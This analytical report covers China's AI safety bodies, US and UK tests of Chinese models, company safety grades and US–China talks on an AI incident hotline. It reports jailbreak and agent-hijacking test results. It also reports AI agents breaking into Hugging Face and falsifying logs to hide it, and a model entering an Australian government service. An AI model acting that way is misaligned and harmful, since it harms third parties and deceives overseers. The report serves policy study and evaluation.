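The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state think tank CAICT. In 2025, AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. An official of China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it. When the Communist Party called in 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, many observers expected a body that would test models in China, but the association mainly represents China abroad.

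Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that WAICO, then still a plan, would take over the Association's international role. That would not fill the gap in testing, because testing is not among WAICO's priorities.

The Association's members do more safety work than the Association itself. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for monitoring and managing frontier risks. They then used it to assess Chinese and foreign models for risks including strategic deception and help with weapons, running the tests on the British institute's Inspect software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results showed Chinese researchers moving closer to British and American ones in the risks they studied and the methods they used.

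CAICT also tests models, and it has widened its safety benchmark to cover frontier risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for its first round of assessments in 2026. This is a much weaker check than an inspection, because a company with something to hide can decline to take part. China has therefore met its Bletchley commitment on public research better than the one on company transparency, but no Chinese public body is known to have blocked a model because of a catastrophic risk.

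### Foreign tests of Chinese models

Safeguards can work even if a company never describes them, so it is useful to test the models directly. The most detailed tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Testers made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a form of words that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of these requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also tried to hijack AI agents by giving them malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. Hijacked agents sent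 fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole passwords in the simulation.

Z.ai did better in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the company's new model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 known hijacking attacks worked on it. But when the testers gave it ten practical tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws, without saying that they meant harm, it never refused. It answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

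Later that month the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies.

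The American government has an interest in these results. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said they showed "that American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also marked DeepSeek down for repeating Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, though a Chinese regulator might count those answers as a success.

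The tests also have technical limits. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese model on its own servers from the published weights, but used the American models as customers get them, with the companies' extra filters switched on. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service, which may also have filters. The biology test measured how much detail a model gave, not whether it was correct, so detailed but wrong answers counted as dangerous. In the Moonshot test, the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities, so that test cannot show whose safeguards were better.

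The first of these limits is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because anyone can download an open model and run it without the developer's filters, or remove its refusals altogether. China's rules on keywords and monitoring apply to services offered to the public, so most of their protection is lost when someone abroad downloads the weights. The danger is smaller for now because Chinese models are less capable than American ones. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 model in 2026 and estimated the American lead at roughly eight months.

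Some Chinese findings support the American ones, which makes the American findings harder to dismiss as propaganda. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI monitors frontier models independently. According to the title of its report for the first quarter of 2026, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia helped write the Shanghai framework and has an interest in showing that Chinese safety work matters, but a finding of stagnation does not serve that interest.

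### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their safety practices as well as their models. For its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators and graded companies in six areas. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

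| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | D- |
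| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

The three Chinese companies are well behind the American leaders, but nationality explains only part of the ranking, since the failing overall grades went to one company each from the United States, China and France. All three Chinese companies got an F for assessing risks. They did better on current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks, privacy and incident response, and Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta in it.

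Part of the gap may come from differences in what companies disclose. The graders relied mainly on public documents, and the institute admits that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It tried to correct for this by surveying the companies and giving the graders a guide to Chinese regulation. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and neither did xAI or Mistral, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The graders could also choose how to weigh the indicators, so small differences in score mean little.

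The institute has its own agenda. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, a cause the institute supports. But its panel included Yi Zeng from Beijing as well as Western academics, and it graded every company harshly, giving none better than a D+ for its plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

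### The same standard for the West

If Truss was right that China cannot be trusted to keep its promises, the companies and governments that would exclude it should be able to show that they keep their own, but their record of doing so since Bletchley is mixed.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which has the best grade in the index, removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. The companies can defend this by citing competition, but Chinese companies can do the same, and a promise that lapses when a rival gets close provides little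 assurance in a tight race.

The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms that everyone can check. Neither company offered to go first.

The United States government has also retreated from some of the Bletchley commitments. Biden's reporting rule is no longer in force, and although President Trump ordered a classified process in June 2026 for testing new models' cyberattack capabilities, participation is voluntary. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no American agency is clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release. It describes a similar problem in China, where the people who understand testing are often not the officials with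 authority.

Other Western governments have done more. A week after the summit, the British government said in a statement to Parliament that its new institute would build public capacity for safety testing, and the institute has done so. The European Union imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. China has no equivalent of the Californian law. It does require an assessment before many AI services reach the public, which the United States does not do nationally, but the assessment does not focus on catastrophic risks.

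China's record is worse than Britain's or the EU's on the frontier risks named at Bletchley. How it compares with the United States' record depends on whether one counts companies or the national government. American companies test for these risks more thoroughly than Chinese companies and publish more about them, but they do much of this by choice and have shown they can change their minds.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

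Sceptics can cite an older agreement, made on 25 September 2015, in which Xi Jinping and President Obama said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, which both countries continued. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it carried no penalties, though the US government had been preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking in the weeks before.

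The American security company FireEye published the best-known measurements in *Red Line Drawn* (2016). It counted 262 network break-ins between early 2013 and June 2016 by 72 groups that it believed worked from China or in its interests. Successful break-ins fell by about 90% over the last two years of that period, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi made his promise.

Analysts still disagree about what caused the decline. Some credit American pressure, including the indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014 and the threatened sanctions. They see the promise as part of what China gave to avoid punishment. Others point to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and his campaign against corruption, which made it harder for officers to hack companies for private profit. The hacking may also have changed more than it declined. If China moved the work from the army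 to more skilled groups under its intelligence ministry, FireEye would have counted fewer break-ins partly because it missed more of them.

Other evidence suggests that China never fully kept the promise. The security company CrowdStrike said it had blocked an intrusion the day after the agreement and others in the following three weeks, mostly at technology and pharmaceutical companies. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the United States charged two men with a long hacking campaign for Chinese intelligence. Britain had obtained a similar promise from Xi, and that same month it accused China of breaking it.

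The case suggests that a Chinese promise on AI may coincide with a real change in behaviour when something is at stake, but that the change may not last. Compliance was hard to judge even though victims and security companies can find a break-in without China's permission. With AI, nobody outside a Chinese laboratory can tell whether it ran a safety test and ignored the result.

### What the Bletchley Declaration can take credit for

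FireEye's figures show that an improvement can follow a promise without resulting from it. Crediting the Bletchley Declaration with a Chinese safety measure requires some idea of what China would have done without the summit.

The same is probably true of the generative AI rules. The Interim Measures were in force, and TC260 had published its draft tests, before the summits began. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* notes that the October 2023 draft had 31 risks in five groups. The 2025 standard also has 31 in five groups, so two years of summits did not lead China to add a group for the dangers governments discussed there.

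The AI Safety Governance Framework is a harder case because it does cover those dangers. But TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gives its purpose as implementing Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which predates Bletchley. This does not rule out foreign influence, since officials have good reason to credit their president rather than a British summit. The material added in 2025 also followed the spread of open models and the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, which would have worried Chinese experts whatever their government had agreed to.

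The best evidence of outside influence is that Chinese companies and researchers imitated foreign work. Seventeen Chinese companies made promises so close to the Seoul ones that they are very unlikely to have arrived at them independently, and Shanghai AI Laboratory used British software to test for risks that British and American researchers had studied first. This influence seems to have come more through scientists and companies than through the Chinese government's promise. China did not adopt the ministers' statement in Seoul, but its companies copied the commitments other companies made there.

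## The direct US–China talks

China has also held talks on AI with the United States alone. Two governments can agree faster than thirty, and they can discuss subjects that hosts of large summits avoid, such as nuclear weapons. Since 2024 these talks have produced a promise about nuclear decisions and a plan for an emergency line on AI. No summit declaration that China has joined includes anything like the emergency line, but the two governments have published very little about how it would work.

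### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI in November 2023 at a summit in Woodside, California, two weeks after Bletchley. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi seemed serious about setting up a channel for AI emergencies. But when the two delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

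Four people who attended gave the newspaper this account. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told it that the Chinese naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Chinese officials could fairly reply that chip controls were the American AI policy that affected them most.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The Los Angeles Times describes the promise as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is too broad, because a government could use AI to detect missiles or suggest targets and still leave the final decision to a person. The promise probably required little of either side, since neither was known to want a machine making that decision. Still, Xi made it two months after China stayed out of the Blueprint for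 Action, the Seoul text on military AI.

Sullivan said he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem interested. They changed their minds in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Officials discussed reviving the emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Even then, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

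### The September 2026 agreement

The formal talks began four months later as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported that the ministry named He and Bessent as the leads. Both have the authority to make deals, but they work mainly on tariffs.

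Before Trump hosted Xi at a summit in Washington, Bessent said the two sides were discussing a formal way to communicate about risks such as uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. The White House published the results of the summit late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

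| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Emergency line | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts agree in substance, which has some value because governments often publish conflicting accounts of what they agreed. The obvious difference is the name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's replacement for a term he dislikes. The Chinese text kept "AI". Reuters reported that month that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, which is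 not the same as adopting it.

The name would matter if officials used it to decide what the channel covers. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and a channel limited to that would not cover the incidents of 2026. The Trump administration probably does not intend such a narrow channel, since it uses the term for AI in general. The Chinese term could be read broadly enough to include political content. Beijing might count a chatbot spreading a banned story as an "AI incident", which Washington would consider speech.

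Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects. Bessent's list is therefore better evidence of what Washington wanted than of what Beijing had accepted.

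### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

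This agreement is known from Bessent's account. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that the agreement is not in any written statement released after the talks. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes those words to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions.

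Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). That gives Bessent's account some support, though the phrase could cover almost anything. China may well accept his account, which fits both Xi's general remark and what Xi told Biden in Lima. But it is hard to hold a government to a promise that only the other side has described. The Biden administration at least put the nuclear promise in writing.

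Bessent also gave more than one version of the rule. He said that humans would take part in "any" military decision, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without human approval would break the first version but might not break the second. A person who presses a button because a machine told him to is also "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations, and that the Chinese army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

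It is unconfirmed whether the AI exchange due in November took place, or whether the two sides had agreed anything further by early December. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange. The Taiwanese news site UDN then reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, was still discussing what the next exchange should cover, and proposed developers' duties before releasing a system. Either government could claim that the presidents' conversation met the deadline, since Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi planned to meet again around the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia.

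### How an alert would travel

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a VOA report on the planned hotline. Both companies were American, and the hotline did not exist yet. But suppose it had, and the agents had also broken into computers in China.

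Somebody first has to find out what happened. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). For a week after the attack ended, Washington could not have learned from OpenAI that American models had carried it out. If the victim had been Chinese, it would have spent that week guessing who was responsible, and American intelligence would have been an obvious suspect.

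Bessent has described a channel through which each government warns the other about its own models. In a case like this, the victim would have to make the first contact and ask whether the attack came from the other side's AI. The public descriptions of the channel include no procedure for asking this and no obligation to answer.

OpenAI would then have had to tell the US government. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days. That deadline is slow for an emergency, and the state office does not communicate with the Chinese government. The White House has not named the federal agency that would run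 the channel, according to Arab48.

An official would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to mention to China. The experts who have suggested thresholds would give different answers in this case:

- Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The break-in at Hugging Face would count, even without a Chinese victim.
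- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in would probably not count unless the agents had done more damage.
- Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The break-in belongs with the accidents, but a category does not settle how bad an accident must be.

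A low threshold would produce many alerts, each revealing a weakness in American systems to a rival. With a high threshold, officials might send no alert until serious harm had occurred, such as the closure of a hospital. Neither government has published a threshold, and Berkowitz found it also unclear what kind of notice each would give the other.

A useful notice could be short. It might give the time of the attack, the systems affected and the technical traces that would let Chinese engineers find and block the agents, and state that the US government had not ordered the attack. Details of how the agents had escaped their test would be more sensitive, because they would show what the model could do. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how the two governments protect such information. He also expects it to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety bodies.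 That would be easier in Washington, which has a government testing centre, than in Beijing.

Beijing would still have to believe the notice. A government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could use the same channel to call it an accident. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one might mistake a technical failure for an attack.

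The response is the least developed part of the plan. Nobody has said publicly whether the sender must shut the model down, whether the recipient may ask for evidence, or how long either should wait before acting. It is also unclear who would take over if the incident looked military. Sisson thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly. The two armed forces have their own working group on crisis communication, which held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

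The Cold War offers a more complete model. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree on rules for nuclear accidents until 1971. Each then had to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and the weapon's owner had to try to make it harmless. The agreement specified what triggered a message, who had to send it and what response was required. No such terms are public for the AI channel, though the Soviet case suggests that rules can be agreed after a channel is set up.

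### What the channel can do

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to concede much. VOA reports that he told a panel talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones.

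Their modest expectations seem right. A channel cannot stop an agent from escaping, and it gives neither side a way to check what the other reports. It is useful in the hours or days when one government is deciding whether to retaliate for something the other did not intend. The channel costs little, and although such situations are rare, a mistake in one could be very damaging.

A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a request for a call between the two defence ministers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, says that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". Regular exchanges about small incidents would give junior officials on each side practice, and might make answering a call in a crisis less of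 a concession.

### Guardrails and chips

Trump's remarks on AI around the Shenzhen meeting are hard to reconcile. At the APEC summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good", but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA. Euronews contrasted his position with Xi's in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together.

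Trump may object to rules made by many countries but not to a bargain between two leaders. This would fit his administration's vote against the UN panel in February. It fits less well with his statement before the September summit that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is". AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that he claimed then that China agreed. But Xi said at the White House that week that the development of AI must always be under human control, which does not suggest that he wanted to leave everything alone.

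Xi's call for coordination is easier to make because it does not commit China to any particular rule or reduce its access to chips. The United States tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before the presidents met. The Commerce Department's new rules restrict remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and cover the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to the Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence.

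Bessent sees no conflict between the controls and the talks. He told CNBC that the agreement on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He has a point about emergencies, since two countries can compete and still want to know about each other's accidents. An agreement to slow down would be much harder to reach while America insists on staying ahead, because Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that a joint limit was meant to keep China behind. Sullivan described the Chinese attitude in this way in 2024.

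The controls have not ended the talks so far, though they nearly derailed the meeting in Geneva. The new rules came out on a Monday, and Xi welcomed Trump that Wednesday. But the dialogue is part of the trade relationship, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. In late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States by only two months, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China has broken off safety talks over other disputes before, suspending arms control discussions in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

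Keeping AI in the trade talks usefully lets the same officials discuss incidents and chips as related subjects. If the two governments ever trade a verified limit on AI for access to hardware, people like He and Bessent would have to negotiate it. But an incident channel would be safer with its own staff and a promise to keep it open whatever happens to tariffs.

### Whether two countries are enough

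The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power and most of the leading developers, so a limit that both accepted would cover most frontier AI. Two governments can also share information that they would not disclose in a meeting of thirty. Trump rejects global rules but is willing to deal with Xi directly, so direct talks may be the only way to get an American commitment on AI before January 2029.

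The record since 2024 gives this argument some support. China stayed out of the Blueprint but later promised Biden that humans would control nuclear decisions, and it agreed to an emergency line that no summit had produced. But the talks have not improved on declarations in every respect. They have produced no public test, threshold or deadline for developers, and the latest promise has no agreed text. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which is an uncomfortable basis for an agreement that their successors will have to keep.

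Countries outside the talks have practical reasons to worry, beyond their status. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. An American agent entering a foreign government's computers is very close to what Triolo expects the channel to handle, but the channel connects only Washington and Beijing.

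Australia can at least ask an ally for information. A country such as Kenya or Peru has less claim on either government, and fewer engineers to work out what caused an incident. If the two powers also decide what counts as an incident or a safe model, other countries may have to accept standards they had no part in writing. China objects to this when it demands equal rights for every country. American allies also have to worry that Washington could accept a promise that mainly protects Americans and, in exchange, relax controls on chips the allies help to make.

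After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, Sweden detected the fallout before the Soviet Union had told anyone about it. The Soviet–American agreement of 1971 didn't help Sweden, because it covered weapons and bound only the two superpowers. That September, governments at the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that requires a state to notify any country that a serious nuclear accident may affect. The Soviet–American hotline stayed in place, since neither arrangement could replace the other. The superpowers could tell their neighbours about radiation without revealing secrets about their weapons.

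A similar convention for AI would need a common definition of an incident, a contact point in each country and a duty to warn those affected. It would not require China and the United States to share their tests, or Trump to accept limits on what American companies build. The two governments have to settle the definition and the contact points for their own channel anyway. They could publish what they agree and let other governments join, though Trump might well call that globalist regulation, and Beijing would have to accept the duty to warn when the agents were Chinese.
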